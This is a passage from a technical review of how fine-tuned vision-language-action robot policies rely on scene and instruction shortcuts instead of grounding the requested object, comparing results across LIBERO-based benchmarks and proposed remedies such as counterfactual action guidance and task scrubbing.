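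| OpenVLA-OFT | removed | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% |
| π0 | given | 96.8% | 98.8% | 95.8% | 85.2% |
| π0 | removed | 28.0% | 26.8% | 3.4% | 15.6% |
| π0.5 | given | 98.8% | 98.2% | 98.0% | 92.4% |
| π0.5 | removed | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% |

OpenVLA-OFT hardly needs its instruction outside the Goal suite. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) also found almost no change on Object when they removed the instruction. But they report a significant drop only on Long, while Fang and colleagues found the collapse on Goal. A collapse on Goal makes more sense because the tasks in that suite share a scene.

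π0 does much worse without its instruction, but this isn't evidence of grounding. A policy with the instruction shortcut needs the instruction too. An empty instruction is also an input the policy never met in fine-tuning, so it could disrupt the movements in ways that have nothing to do with choosing an object.

### Swapped objects and changed tasks

LIBERO-PRO alters LIBERO by changing the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. The position test is the butter-and-milk swap from the first section, with the instruction unchanged. The task test changes the requested object or action.

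Zhou and colleagues first describe single cases. In one, they replaced the salad dressing with a can of alphabet soup and told a policy to put the dressing in the basket, and it picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing without replacing it, the gripper closed on air where the bottle usually stood. The instruction "xxx" produced nearly the same movement as the real instruction. They also moved the target by increasing distances. OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding beyond 0.2 simulator units, and π0.5 beyond about 0.4. In the position test on Goal, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time, and OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded.

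The task results need more caution because Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, found a fault in the released LIBERO-PRO code. In the wording and task tests, the code read the instruction from the file's name, which still contained the original instruction. In the task test, the simulator checked for the new goal, so even a policy with perfect grounding would have failed. In the wording test, a policy would have looked robust to rewording because it never received the new words. LIBERO-PRO's maintainers have acknowledged the fault. Any near-zero task score produced with that code is uninformative.

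Chen and colleagues corrected the code and tested π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7, a VLA from Nvidia, with 500 attempts behind every figure in the table.

| Policy and part | Original | Reworded | New appearance | Positions swapped | Task changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, Spatial | 98.4% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 46.6% | 53.0% |
| π0.5, Object | 98.6% | 99.0% | 94.4% | 18.2% | 11.0% |
| π0.5, Goal | 96.4% | 94.6% | 88.8% | 34.2% | 21.2% |
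| π0.5, Long | 91.8% | 90.8% | 66.8% | 9.4% | 17.0% |
| GR00T-N1.7, Spatial | 93.6% | 88.8% | 93.0% | 1.2% | 51.4% |
| GR00T-N1.7, Object | 95.6% | 97.6% | 86.0% | 0.0% | 9.0% |
| GR00T-N1.7, Goal | 94.2% | 93.8% | 76.0% | 2.2% | 10.0% |
| GR00T-N1.7, Long | 89.0% | 88.4% | 54.6% | 0.2% | 10.2% |

The fault did not affect the position test, where the two studies report similar results for π0.5 on Goal (38% and 34.2%). The main finding of LIBERO-PRO therefore still holds after the correction, although the "collapse to 0.0%" described in its abstract overstates the drop for π0.5.

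The table also shows why an average over many kinds of change can mislead. A policy that repeats a learned movement can still pass when a request is reworded or a bowl is repainted, because the old movement remains correct. That movement becomes wrong when two objects are swapped or the request names a different object. Chen and colleagues report these two groups of changes separately, and in every row the lowest score in the first group is higher than the highest score in the second.

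Most of LIBERO-Plus belongs to the first group. Its 10,030 tasks vary the camera, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, background, image noise and object layout. Rewording the instruction lowered the success rates of the ten policies that Fei and colleagues tested by about 25 percentage points on average, the second-smallest drop of the seven kinds of change. Their layout test both adds objects to the table and moves the target. When they tested these changes separately, the extra objects made little difference to five of the policies, including π0, but moving the target reduced success sharply. They also changed which object the instruction requested, for instance asking for the tomato sauce when the training task was to fetch the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm still tended to carry out the original task.

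Newer policies have high overall scores on LIBERO-Plus. *ΔWAM* reaches 87.8%, and 91.2% with reworded instructions. It improves most on changed starting poses, wording and image noise, and the paper acknowledges that the method doesn't by itself solve large rearrangements of the scene. A high overall score is good evidence of robustness, but it gives little evidence about whether the policy would reach for the butter if it were moved.

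### A different request in the same scene

Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF, a benchmark that keeps the layout fixed and changes only the instruction. Its 50 tasks are feasible in LIBERO scenes but had few or no demonstrations there. In some tasks, the target object was only in the background during training, and in others it never appeared in the fine-tuning data.

An attempt counts as a faithful reach if the gripper touches the requested object and as a biased reach if it touches the object from the scene's training task. The same attempt can count as both. The table shows averages over the four groups of tasks.

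| Policy | Touches requested object | Touches training object | Completes requested task | Completes training task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

When told to do a different task, OpenVLA-OFT still completes the old one almost four times out of five. It also scores highly without any instruction. Together, these results are good evidence of a scene shortcut, in which the model infers the task from the scene instead of following the instruction.

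Fang and colleagues then removed the training-task object from the Spatial scenes and repeated the same requests. Averaged over the three policies, contact with the requested object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and success rose from 20% to 40%. So seeing the familiar object makes the arm more likely to go to it, in addition to any habit of going to a particular spot. These policies can often reach the requested object when the familiar one is absent.

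### Subtracting the habit

The same paper proposes a remedy that works while the policy runs, called counterfactual action guidance (CAG). At each step, CAG predicts the next chunk of movement twice, once with the instruction and once without it. The difference between the two predictions is an estimate of what the instruction contributes. CAG then enlarges that difference:

a = a_without + ω (a_with − a_without)

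With ω = 1, this is the ordinary policy. Suppose the hand would move straight ahead without an instruction and 2 cm to the right with one. With ω = 1.5, it would move 3 cm to the right. Fang and colleagues use ω = 1.5 for π0 and π0.5, and ω = 3.0 for OpenVLA-OFT.

The prediction without an instruction can come from the same policy with its text removed, which requires no training, or from a second policy trained only on images and movements. For π0.5, the first version raised contact with the requested object from 30.8% to 40.5% and success from 13.2% to 16.8%. The second version raised them to 46.3% and 21.7%, and lowered completion of the old task from 60.9% to 36.2%. Completion of the old task therefore fell by 24.7 points while success on the new one rose by 8.5, so CAG is better at stopping the old task than at completing the requested one. On a real arm, the second version raised contact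 by 9.4 points and success by 17.2 on average. The extra prediction increased the delay per chunk from 80 to about 130 milliseconds.

Guo and colleagues tried classifier-free guidance, the image-generation technique that inspired CAG, on π0.5 in scenes where sixteen tasks were possible. Performance got worse even on familiar tasks and layouts, where their score for choosing the right target fell from 93.6 to 55.9 at a guidance scale of 1.2, and to 43.6 at 1.5. They explain that when a scene goes with one task, the prediction without an instruction clearly reflects the habit, so subtracting it makes sense. With sixteen possible tasks, that prediction is a guess among them, and subtracting it mostly adds noise.

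CAG strengthens whatever effect the instruction has, so if the word "butter" sends the arm to where the butter used to be, CAG should send it there more firmly. Neither paper tests this limit, and the reported gains on LIBERO-CF can't rule it out because LIBERO-CF keeps every object in place.

### Arms that return to the old place

In *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, Li (2025) found that the target in LIBERO's Object suite is always in one of two places, the centre in five tasks and the top right in the other five. Li ran the five centre tasks with the instruction to pick up the cream cheese, and the five top-right tasks with the instruction to pick up the alphabet soup, whatever the real target was. Both products were in the scene, so a policy that found the named object would have picked up the wrong thing for the task. The four policies Li tested still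 completed 86% to 99% of the original tasks. When Li moved the targets to a third place, all four scored 0%. The arm went to the target's old position, picked up whatever was there and dropped it in the basket.

The wrong-instruction test alone can't show which shortcut a model uses, because the scene's usual target and the cream cheese's usual place are both in the centre, and either shortcut sends the arm there. The results for missing instructions help distinguish the two. OpenVLA-OFT scores 99% on Object with a wrong instruction and 98.2% with none, so it can succeed from the scene alone. π0 scores 94% with a wrong instruction associated with the right place, but only 28% with a blank one in Li's own test. π0 apparently needs the instruction, and uses it to choose a place rather than an object. Zhang and colleagues, who record where the gripper first closes, also conclude that the π models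 follow the instruction to a familiar place.

The overlap between the two places also matters for LIBERO-CF. In an Object scene, the newly requested item and the scene's original target may have usually been in the same position in their training tasks. If the instruction led the robot to reach for that position, it would reach for the original target, and the test would count this as bias towards the scene.

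*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) describes a policy that had learned to put a named fruit on a plate and was tested with both of the changes needed to separate the shortcuts. When the instruction named another fruit in the scene, the policy still reached for the original one in all 10 attempts. When the target swapped places with another fruit, the policy grasped the target in 3 of 18 attempts and went to its old location in the other 15. Apart from the three successes, these results match the pattern a scene shortcut would produce in the butter example.

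Chen and colleagues examined what π0.5 does when it fails. They ran 381 attempts with altered scenes or instructions, and a person compared each recording with the original task, the requested task and the other training tasks. In 69% of attempts, the policy carried out a familiar behaviour, either the original task (200 attempts), another training task (59) or a mixture (5). It followed the change, at least approximately, in 27% and made no coherent movement in 4%. A second person labelled 117 of the recordings and agreed with the first on whether the behaviour was familiar in 91% of them.

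These percentages depend on which changes the set includes. The familiar behaviour still largely works when the target moves 10 cm or the instruction rewords a location, and these two changes account for 72 of the 101 attempts that were correct or nearly so. Of the 291 attempts with other changes, only 29 (10%) met that standard.

In the Goal scene, changing the instruction often made the policy carry out the wrong task from the demonstrations. This happened in 21 of 30 attempts when several parts of the instruction changed at once. The tasks share the same scene, so the scene couldn't have determined which one the policy carried out, and the policy must have been responding to the words. In Spatial, where every demonstration ends at the plate, naming a new destination had no effect in any of 30 attempts.

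When Chen and colleagues moved the target by 10 cm, π0.5 followed it in 25 of 30 attempts. In the study's smallest but most informative test, they swapped the target with another object, then moved that object 10 cm from the target's old place. The arm followed the wrong object to its new position in all nine attempts. A robot replaying fixed coordinates would have missed it. The policy chose roughly where to go from the instruction or the scene, then used the camera to find whatever was nearby. Results from Fei and colleagues fit this explanation. Success fell to nearly zero with all cameras blacked out, but three policies still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts with only the wrist camera working.

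The same failure appears outside simulation. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 400 demonstrations with a real arm, all using the same layout of four objects and a box. The policy succeeded in 40 of 40 attempts in that layout, but in only 3 of 40 when the objects and box were in new positions. With two of the cans swapped, it succeeded in 4 of 20.

### When the scene cannot give the task away

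A natural response is to train policies on tasks that require language. *InstructMove* (2026) proposes a benchmark of such tasks, in which several actions are possible and only the instruction determines which one is correct.

*InstructMove* applies this to picking and placing among similar-looking objects. RoboFollow, the benchmark by Guo and colleagues, also tests what a policy has learned from such training. It has 75 tasks in six starting scenes, which leaves 3.78 bits of uncertainty about the task once the scene is known, compared with 0.88 bits in LIBERO. Without an instruction, π0.5 averages 12.3 out of 100 for choosing the right target, so a policy largely cannot use the scene as a shortcut for choosing the target.

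A policy can still learn the instruction shortcut, because training doesn't deliberately vary the layout. In one group of tasks, the robot has to pick among similar or identical objects by their relation to others, such as "to the left of". On the training layout, π0 scored 98.2 for choosing the right target and π0.5 scored 99.1. After Guo and colleagues swapped the objects' positions, π0 fell to 0.0 and π0.5 to 45.5. A policy choosing at random would sometimes have been right, so π0's score of zero suggests that it kept going to where the target had been in training.

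In another group, the instruction names an object by colour, size or shape. Both policies scored 77.5 after the swap, down from 95.6 for π0 and 100 for π0.5. This is some of the best evidence that fine-tuned VLAs can find a named object in a new position. On the same test, GR00T N1.6 fell from 70.9 to 23.7 and X-VLA from 76.7 to 6.8. The π models scored lower on new combinations of familiar attributes than on the swap, at 36.3 and 32.4.

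More demonstrations of the same kind help little. Doubling the demonstrations per task from 25 to 50 raised π0.5's score after a swap from 69.8 to 75.7, but its score on the training layout rose by nearly as much. Chen and colleagues trained π0.5 on a quarter, half and all of the LIBERO demonstrations. As the data increased, success with swapped positions barely changed on three parts of the benchmark and fell from 39.6% to 23.8% on Object. They trained only one policy on each amount of data, so the fall may be due to chance, but the gap between the training and swapped layouts showed no sign of closing.

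### Whether a moved object is just harder to reach

A policy might recognise the butter in its new position and still fail because it has never practised moving there. LIBERO-Plus provides some support for this objection: changing only the arm's starting pose cut π0's success rate from 94.2% to 6.6% and OpenVLA-OFT's from 97.1% to 37.2%. Unfamiliar movements are clearly a problem for these policies, so a low success rate after an object is moved doesn't by itself show poor grounding. The same limitation applies to the displacement curves in LIBERO-PRO.

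Recording where the arm goes greatly helps distinguish grounding failures from grasping failures. If the policy knew where the butter was and lacked only the skill to grasp it, the arm should still head towards B. In Li's test and in the nine attempts with a swapped and shifted object, the arm went to the old place and competently handled the wrong object. LIBERO-CF also counts contacts separately from successes. On its long tasks, π0.5 touched the requested object in 51.6% of attempts but completed the task in only 15.8%, so the success rate alone would make its grounding look much worse than it is.

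Chen and colleagues also checked that the altered tasks were physically possible. A scripted controller that read the target from the instruction and got its true position from the simulator completed 90 of 100 attempts in the changed-task test on Object, where π0.5 managed 11%. This rules out impossible tasks and missing instructions as explanations for π0.5's low score, but π0.5 still may not have learned the necessary movements.

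Li comes closer to showing that with 20 new tasks that combine places the policy had already learned to reach. For example, the training data include putting the cream cheese in the bowl and putting the bowl on the cabinet, and the new task is to put the cream cheese on the cabinet. π0 succeeded in 9% of attempts. When Li gave it the first training instruction and switched to the second partway through, it succeeded in 69%.

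A more elaborate method reached 83%. Li averaged the network's internal values at the instruction's tokens over 20 demonstrations of each training task, which gives one set of values, T₁ or T₂, per task. While the policy ran, Li added

(1 − 2α)(T₁ − T₂)

to the current values, with α rising from 0 to 1. This pushes the policy towards the first task at the start and the second at the end. The necessary movements were therefore available to π0, and a lack of motor skill can't explain most of the original failures.

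The method does not give π0 any grounding, though. In one task, orange juice stood where the wine bottle had been in training, and the bottle stood elsewhere within reach. Li made π0 pick up the juice by using the values for the wine bottle. A version of this method succeeded 85% of the time over the four tasks with replaced objects, but only because the policy treated "wine bottle" as the name of a place.

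RoboFollow is designed to control for how well a model can carry out movements. Its test actions stay within what the demonstrations covered, its objects are simple to handle, and it scores choosing a target separately from completing the action. π0's drop from 98.2 to 0.0 is in the score for choosing a target.

### The same reach from different causes

With the right pair of changes, these tests can identify which cue a policy follows, but they can't establish whether its backbone still locates the butter. The arm can go to A either because the backbone has lost that ability or because another cue overrides it. After Fang and colleagues removed the familiar object, their policies touched the requested one more often, which suggests that they had kept some ability to find it. But a policy with weaker grounding would also touch the right object more often when there are fewer objects on the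 table.

The tests also don't show that fine-tuning caused the failure, because they examine only the fine-tuned policy. Guo and colleagues asked PaliGemma, before any robot training, 20 questions about the objects, colours and positions in one of their simulated scenes, and it answered one correctly. The backbone of π0.5 answered two correctly before fine-tuning on their tasks and three afterwards. The questions may not have suited PaliGemma, but on this evidence there was little knowledge of the scene for fine-tuning to destroy.

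They also built a policy on Qwen3-VL, a newer VLM that answered 19 of the 20 questions. After fine-tuning, that policy scored 67.9 for choosing the right target on the training layout and 6.3 when the objects changed places. The backbone could describe the scene before fine-tuning, so in this case the problem arose later. The low score is equally compatible with a backbone that lost this ability in training and with one that kept it while the action expert relied on the old positions.

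## Experiments that build a false cue into the training data

To find out what makes a policy fail in these ways, researchers have to control its training data. They can add a cue to the recordings that predicts the right movement, train a policy on them, and then test it where the cue no longer predicts that movement. If the same kind of policy does better in this test after training on recordings without the cue, the cue caused the failure. In some experiments, an irrelevant visual feature, such as the camera angle, reveals the task, which encourages a scene shortcut. In others, each object stays in its own part of the table, which encourages an instruction shortcut.

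### A camera angle that gives away the task

Pooled datasets seem to contain such cues already. Xing and colleagues told three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment to put a spoon on a towel in SimplerEnv, and all three kept picking up a Coke can, a task from a different sub-dataset. It is hard to tell which feature of the scene caused the error when the pool is so large, so they built a small case in which they knew which feature was responsible.

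They divided the bowl tasks in LIBERO-Spatial into two groups and rendered each group from its own range of camera angles, with 200 demonstrations per task. For the test, they swapped the ranges, so a task from the first group appeared from an angle that had always gone with the second. People watched the videos and scored each attempt 1 if the policy clearly did what had been paired with the camera angle in training, 0 if it tried to follow the instruction (successfully or not), and 0.5 if the behaviour was unclear. The average score is the shortcut degree.

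Two of the policies, MiniVLA (a VLA with under a billion parameters) and Diffusion Policy (which takes no instruction), were trained from scratch. The third, π0, was pretrained on large robot datasets and then fine-tuned with LoRA. When the ranges of camera angles were narrow and far apart, all three policies, including the pretrained π0, followed the camera angle and never completed the requested task. Widening the ranges or bringing them closer together weakened the shortcut in all three and raised success above zero. Adding more bowl positions to each group helped MiniVLA and π0 but not Diffusion Policy, which had no instruction to use instead of the camera angle.

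The shortcut degree fell before success began to rise, so a policy can stop making the wrong movement well before it learns the right one. Xing and colleagues searched for the angles at which each model's behaviour changed and ran the tests there, so the results are better evidence of the direction of these effects than of their size.

In one case, adding viewpoints made MiniVLA perform worse. Its success in the crossed test fell to zero when Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each of the ten tasks its own. The entropy argument predicts this, because knowing the viewpoint leaves about 2.3 bits of uncertainty about the task when five tasks share it, and none when only one task uses it.

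Failing the crossed test is strong evidence of a scene shortcut. Xing and colleagues had removed the second bowl from these scenes, so a policy that fails has ignored both the instruction and the only bowl in view. Passing is much weaker evidence of grounding, because a policy could go to the only bowl without using the instruction, or go to the place it learned to associate with a phrase such as "in the top drawer" without looking for the bowl.

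Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found the same basic result when they ran the viewpoint test on their own VLA in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*. The VLA never succeeded with the viewpoints exchanged, and its shortcut degree was 0.73. Their method, DILL, trains the policy to predict a summary of the coming video frames that should stay the same when the camera or background changes. With DILL, success rose to 58% and the shortcut degree fell to 0.05. DILL also trains on extra footage with altered viewpoints, which the plain policy did not get, so the prediction task may not account for all of the improvement.

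### Breaking the link with new or altered recordings

Xing and colleagues repeated the experiment with a real arm, two cameras, and a tissue bag and a snack bag on the same table. They used only the left camera to record 20 demonstrations of putting the tissue bag on a plate, and only the right camera to record 20 with the snack bag. They fine-tuned π0 on these demonstrations, then tested it with each instruction paired with the other camera. It succeeded in 20% of attempts and had a shortcut degree of 0.6.

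To bridge the two sets, Xing and colleagues then added recordings of a third task, putting paper in a basket, from both cameras. Success in the crossed test rose to 75% and the shortcut disappeared, although the training data still contained no view of the snack-bag task from the left. This is probably because each camera now goes with two instructions, so a policy that ignores the words will make mistakes unless something else in the image reveals the new task. However, the added recordings also gave π0 more data, and Xing and colleagues report no comparison with extra recordings of the original pairs of camera and task.

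Another remedy needs no new recordings. The researchers used ZeroNVS, a model that generates a view of a scene from a new angle, to redraw every image as if the other camera had taken it. Success rose to 55% and the shortcut degree fell to 0.15. They ran ten attempts per condition, so each success rate probably comes from 20 attempts. If so, the bridge succeeded 15 times and the synthetic views 11 times, a difference that could easily be chance. The bridge's improvement from 4 successes to 15 is much less likely to be chance.

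In a further experiment, several cues indicated which task to do. π0 learned to put a banana on a plate from recordings made with the left camera and a yellow tablecloth, and to put a watermelon on the plate from recordings made with the right camera and no tablecloth. Each recording contained only one of the fruits, but both were on the table in the test. To break the link between these cues and the task, Xing and colleagues cut the fruit out of each training image, filled in the background and pasted the other fruit in the same spot as the new target, so the recorded movement still fit. They also pasted the original fruit elsewhere in the image as a distractor.

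The shortcut degree fell from 0.8 to 0.25 on the real arm, and from 1.0 to 0.68 in a SimplerEnv version of the experiment. The paper doesn't report how often the robot completed the task. Still, of the remedies tested, this one comes closest to training grounding directly, because either fruit can now be in either place and the policy must use both the word and the picture to determine where to reach.

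### Words that go with places

A false cue can also come from the instruction. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* describes a simulated coffee-making task in which the robot must choose between two objects.

In this 2026 study, the training data paired the word "red" with a downward movement. When the red object was at the top instead, GR00T-N1.6 chose correctly in 5% of attempts, compared with 50% for guessing. It scored 100% when the instruction said "top" or "bottom", so it was responding to words, but it had apparently learned to treat "red" as "down". Of the other two policies, Being-H0.5 tended to take the upper object regardless of the instruction, and π0.5 scored between 35% and 70% and often stalled.

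Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, varied how precisely an object's name predicts its position. Their simulated robot has to grasp one of five objects: an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug or a marker. At the first three levels, each object has its own region of the table, and the regions grow from level to level. At the fourth, any object can be anywhere, so its name no longer predicts its position. Controllers with access to the objects' true positions produced the demonstrations.

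The study trained new policies at each level, starting from π0.5 and from SmolVLA, a small open VLA with 450 million parameters. It separately counted how often the robot held the requested object at the end, grasped any object along the way, and ended with its hand within 5 cm of the requested object.

| Policy | Area for each object | Holds requested object | Grasped anything | Ended near requested object |
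|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 4 × 6 cm | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| SmolVLA | 8 × 12 cm | 37% | 48% | 93% |
| SmolVLA | 12 × 16 cm | 41% | 50% | 100% |
| SmolVLA | 35 × 50 cm (whole area) | 2% | 12% | 4% |
| π0.5 | 12 × 16 cm | 10% | 11% | 60% |
| π0.5 | 35 × 50 cm (whole area) | 6% | 15% | 16% |

Much of SmolVLA's fall from 90% to 2% is a failure to grasp rather than a loss of grounding. At the two middle levels, the hand nearly always ended near the right object, but the robot grasped something in only about half of the attempts. Across all four levels, the rate of grasping anything fell from 98% to 12%. Emukpere and colleagues conclude that the policies lose track of the target but keep their grasping skill. These numbers are hard to reconcile with the claim that grasping skill is kept.

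The middle levels also show that SmolVLA was using its cameras. A hand that always stopped at the centre of a 12 × 16 cm region would end within 5 cm of a randomly placed object about 41% of the time, but SmolVLA did so 100% of the time. This resembles Chen and colleagues' finding that π0.5 chose a rough area and then used vision to find whatever was there.

That strategy cannot work when objects can be anywhere on the table. SmolVLA's hand ended within 5 cm of the requested object about 4% of the time, which is what stopping at a random point would produce. It grasped something in 12 of 100 attempts, and in 2 of those 12 it held the requested object, roughly what choosing among five objects at random would produce. π0.5 ended within 5 cm 16% of the time, clearly above chance, so it retained some ability to find the object.

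### Familiar objects in unfamiliar regions

A second experiment by Emukpere and colleagues kept the grasping easy. It returned to the small 4 × 6 cm regions, but each object appeared in three of the five regions during training and in one of the other two at test. SmolVLA's training data included every object and reaches to every region, so only the pairing was new.

On familiar pairings, SmolVLA succeeded in 44% of attempts and ended near the requested object in all of them. On new pairings, it never succeeded, and it ended near the requested object in 2% of attempts. It grasped something in 31% of attempts, down from 57%, so its grasping worsened much less than its choice of target.

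None of those 31 grasps ended in success. If SmolVLA had chosen among the five objects at random, the chance of never picking the right one in 31 grasps would be about one in a thousand. It was probably going to regions where the requested object had been during training and picking up whatever was there.

Yet SmolVLA reached all the familiar pairings, while a policy that remembered one place for each object would have reached only about a third. It must have used the image to tell which of the three regions held the object, or recognised the arrangement as a whole. What it learned did not extend to the other two regions. The training loss didn't favour a more general rule, because searching for the apple in three regions and searching everywhere lead to the same predicted movements on the training data. Varying an object's position therefore prevents a policy from succeeding in training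 by memorising one place per object, but doesn't guarantee that it learns to find the object in general.

Yang, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scene, Different Task*, report a similar weakness for sequences of steps. Their demonstrations cover every step, such as picking up the yellow cube or placing something on the green plate, but only some combinations. Fine-tuned VLAs often do well on the demonstrated combinations but struggle with new ones.

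### More demonstrations and fewer objects

Emukpere and colleagues found no clear improvement from using more demonstrations, even with fully random placement, where a policy can't lower its loss by remembering places instead of finding the named object. When they went from 10,000 demonstrations to 100,000, SmolVLA's success rate went from 2% to 1%, and π0.5's from 4% to 6%. Each figure comes from 100 attempts, so changes this small could be due to chance.

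This is weaker evidence against more data than it seems. The default training for this level runs for 30,000 steps of 128 examples each, or 3.8 million examples, while the large dataset contains about 5 million time steps. If Emukpere and colleagues kept the default length, the policy went through the small dataset more than seven times but didn't finish the large one once. The test would then have varied the diversity of the examples but not the amount of training, and longer training might have helped.

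They also tested SmolVLA with fewer objects. It succeeded in 15% of attempts with one object on the table and 2% with two. They take this to confirm that the failures come from choosing the target rather than from executing the grasp. But SmolVLA had no target to choose in the one-object test and still failed 85% of the time, so it has other problems as well.

SmolVLA also grasped anything at all less often with the second object present, with the rate falling from 24% to 4%. An arm that picked one of the two objects at random would still have grasped something about as often as before, so SmolVLA had become worse at heading for any object, not only at choosing the right one.

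π0.5's failure in this study can't come from damage that the fine-tuning did to its backbone, because Emukpere and colleagues trained only its action expert. Either the expert never learned to read the object's location from the backbone's features, or those features did not contain the location in a usable form. Driess and colleagues' finding that frozen web-trained features are a poor basis for control makes the second possibility a serious one, although π0.5's backbone had already been through robot training.

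### The same recordings, different networks

In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) kept the recordings the same and changed the network instead. They took two of LIBERO's Spatial tasks, gave each its own viewpoint as Xing and colleagues had done, and trained seven policies at three distances between the viewpoints. They counted an attempt as following the cue if the gripper first closed nearer to the wrong bowl position.

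SmolVLA never followed the cue, while π0 and π0.5 followed it almost every time at the largest distance. Gerigk and colleagues also built versions of SmolVLA on other VLMs, and the version with PaliGemma was the most prone to the shortcut. The policy built on Qwen2.5-VL also followed the cue often, even though Qwen2.5-VL had the best general benchmark scores of the VLMs they tried.

They conclude that the choice of VLM matters, and it probably does, but replacing the VLM also deprives SmolVLA's action expert of the features it learned to use in earlier robot training. A fairer baseline is SmolVLA with its original VLM and an untrained action expert. At the largest viewpoint distance, that version followed the cue in 17% of attempts, compared with 45% for a version with an older VLM from the same family. The rates varied so much across three training runs that this difference may be due to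 chance.

The effect of earlier robot training is clearer. In a second simulator, RoboTwin, the robot had to put a cube on the left or right mat, and during training the background colour indicated the correct side. SmolVLA, which had earlier robot training, never followed the background, while the same network with an untrained action expert always did. Such training doesn't always prevent the shortcut, however, because π0 and π0.5 also had it and followed the background every time.

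A model that doesn't follow the cue may still fail the task. When the cue and the instruction conflicted, SmolVLA succeeded in only 10% of attempts in LIBERO and 5% in RoboTwin. The planted cue apparently disrupted the model's behaviour without determining it.

### Where the cue enters the network

To see whether a policy will follow the cue without running the robot, Gerigk and colleagues compare the network's internal values at the action tokens. Let h be the average of these values in the last layer, for an image and instruction that never went together in training. Let c_task be the usual value of h for the training pair with the same instruction, and c_cue the usual value for the pair with the same viewpoint. The action margin is

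m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖

If h is 2 units from c_task and 8 from c_cue, and c_task and c_cue are 10 units apart, the margin is (2 − 8)/10 = −0.6, and the network is close to its usual state for the instructed task. A positive margin means the network is closer to the state that goes with the viewpoint.

Across the 21 combinations of policy and viewpoint distance, the margin had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the rate of following the cue (Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair). The margin is therefore a useful early warning, but it explains less than the correlation might suggest. The last layer's action tokens come just before the output, so the margin comes close to measuring the movement itself.

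Gerigk and colleagues also measured how the margin changed under attention knockouts, in which they stopped the action tokens from attending to the image, the instruction, the robot's state or the other action tokens, one layer at a time. In π0, SmolVLA and the SmolVLA version with the older VLM, attention to the image in early layers pushed the action tokens towards the cue. In SmolVLA, attention to the instruction in later layers pushed them away from it. In the other two policies, which were more prone to the shortcut, this correction was weak or pushed the tokens further towards the cue.

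So SmolVLA did process the misleading viewpoint, but the instruction outweighed it. The knockouts can't show whether any of these policies located the bowl, because blocking attention to the image removes both the viewpoint and the bowl's position.

### Making the image a less reliable guide

Gerigk and colleagues' remedy, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier during training. The classifier averages the visual tokens from all the cameras and guesses which task the recording shows. The total loss is

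L = L_action + w × L_task

where L_task is the classifier's error and w sets its weight. Between the classifier and the visual tokens sits a gradient reversal layer. It passes the tokens forward unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient on the way back. The classifier therefore learns to guess the task better, while the part of the network that produces the visual tokens changes in whatever way makes the guess worse. SmolVLA normally keeps its image encoder and language model frozen, so there they add a small trainable layer for the reversed gradient to act on.

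The table shows averages over three training runs, before and after scrubbing. "Crossed" means that the cue and the instruction disagree.

| Test and policy | Follows the cue | Success, crossed | Success, as in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, SmolVLA | 0% → 0% | 10% → 73% | 62% → 74% |
| LIBERO, MiniVLA | 100% → 0% | 0% → 26% | 50% → 44% |
| LIBERO, π0 | 99% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 70% → 69% |
| LIBERO, π0.5 | 100% → 28% | 0% → 28% | 66% → 45% |
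| RoboTwin, SmolVLA | 0% → 0% | 5% → 86% | 98% → 95% |
| RoboTwin, π0 | 100% → 0% | 0% → 62% | 94% → 85% |
| RoboTwin, π0.5 | 100% → 39% | 0% → 39% | 97% → 57% |

These are large improvements from a simple change, although the change also makes π0.5 much less successful on the familiar pairs. Its LIBERO average also combines two runs in which scrubbing worked with a third in which the policy still followed the cue about 90% of the time.

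In one test, a real robot had to put a cup on the left or the right, and during training the cup's colour and a towel in the background indicated the correct side. Scrubbing raised success in the crossed test from 47.5% to 92.5% for SmolVLA and from 0% to 100% for the version with the older VLM. Each figure comes from one training run.

Gerigk and colleagues chose w separately for each policy and simulator based on success in the crossed test. A developer who doesn't know which false cue the data contain would not have this test for choosing w. The method also needs a label for each task, and the researchers tried it only with two tasks at a time.

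Scrubbing doesn't erase the task from the image. After training, a simple classifier could still read it from the visual tokens. Gerigk and colleagues' explanation is that the visual tokens keep shifting during training, which makes them an unreliable guide to the task, while the instruction stays the same. In support, they measure how far the action tokens move when only the instruction changes (S_L) and when only the visual cue changes (S_V), along the line between the two tasks' usual states:

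language share = |S_L| / (|S_L| + |S_V|)

This share rises sharply with scrubbing, but a high share is not enough to stop a model from following the cue. Penalising the action tokens for attending to the image, instead of scrubbing, raised the share above 90% in every model evaluated, yet π0 still followed the cue in 68% of attempts and π0.5 in 79%.

### Resisting one cue and following another

The shortcut appeared or disappeared when Xing and colleagues changed the data but kept each network the same, and also when Gerigk and colleagues changed the network but kept the data the same. A policy can learn a false cue only if the data contain it, but the backbone and any earlier robot training affect whether the policy uses it.

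Some preferences for one cue over another seem common to many networks. Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Up Strategically*, trained six robot policies on data in which each colour always went with one type of object, for example blue with stars and red with cups. They then asked for a blue cup when the table held only a blue star and a red cup. All six policies chose the matching colour more often than the matching object type. When π0.5 followed one of the two, it followed colour about 79% of the time. Both words had predicted the target equally well in training, so the preference must come from how easily the networks learn each one.

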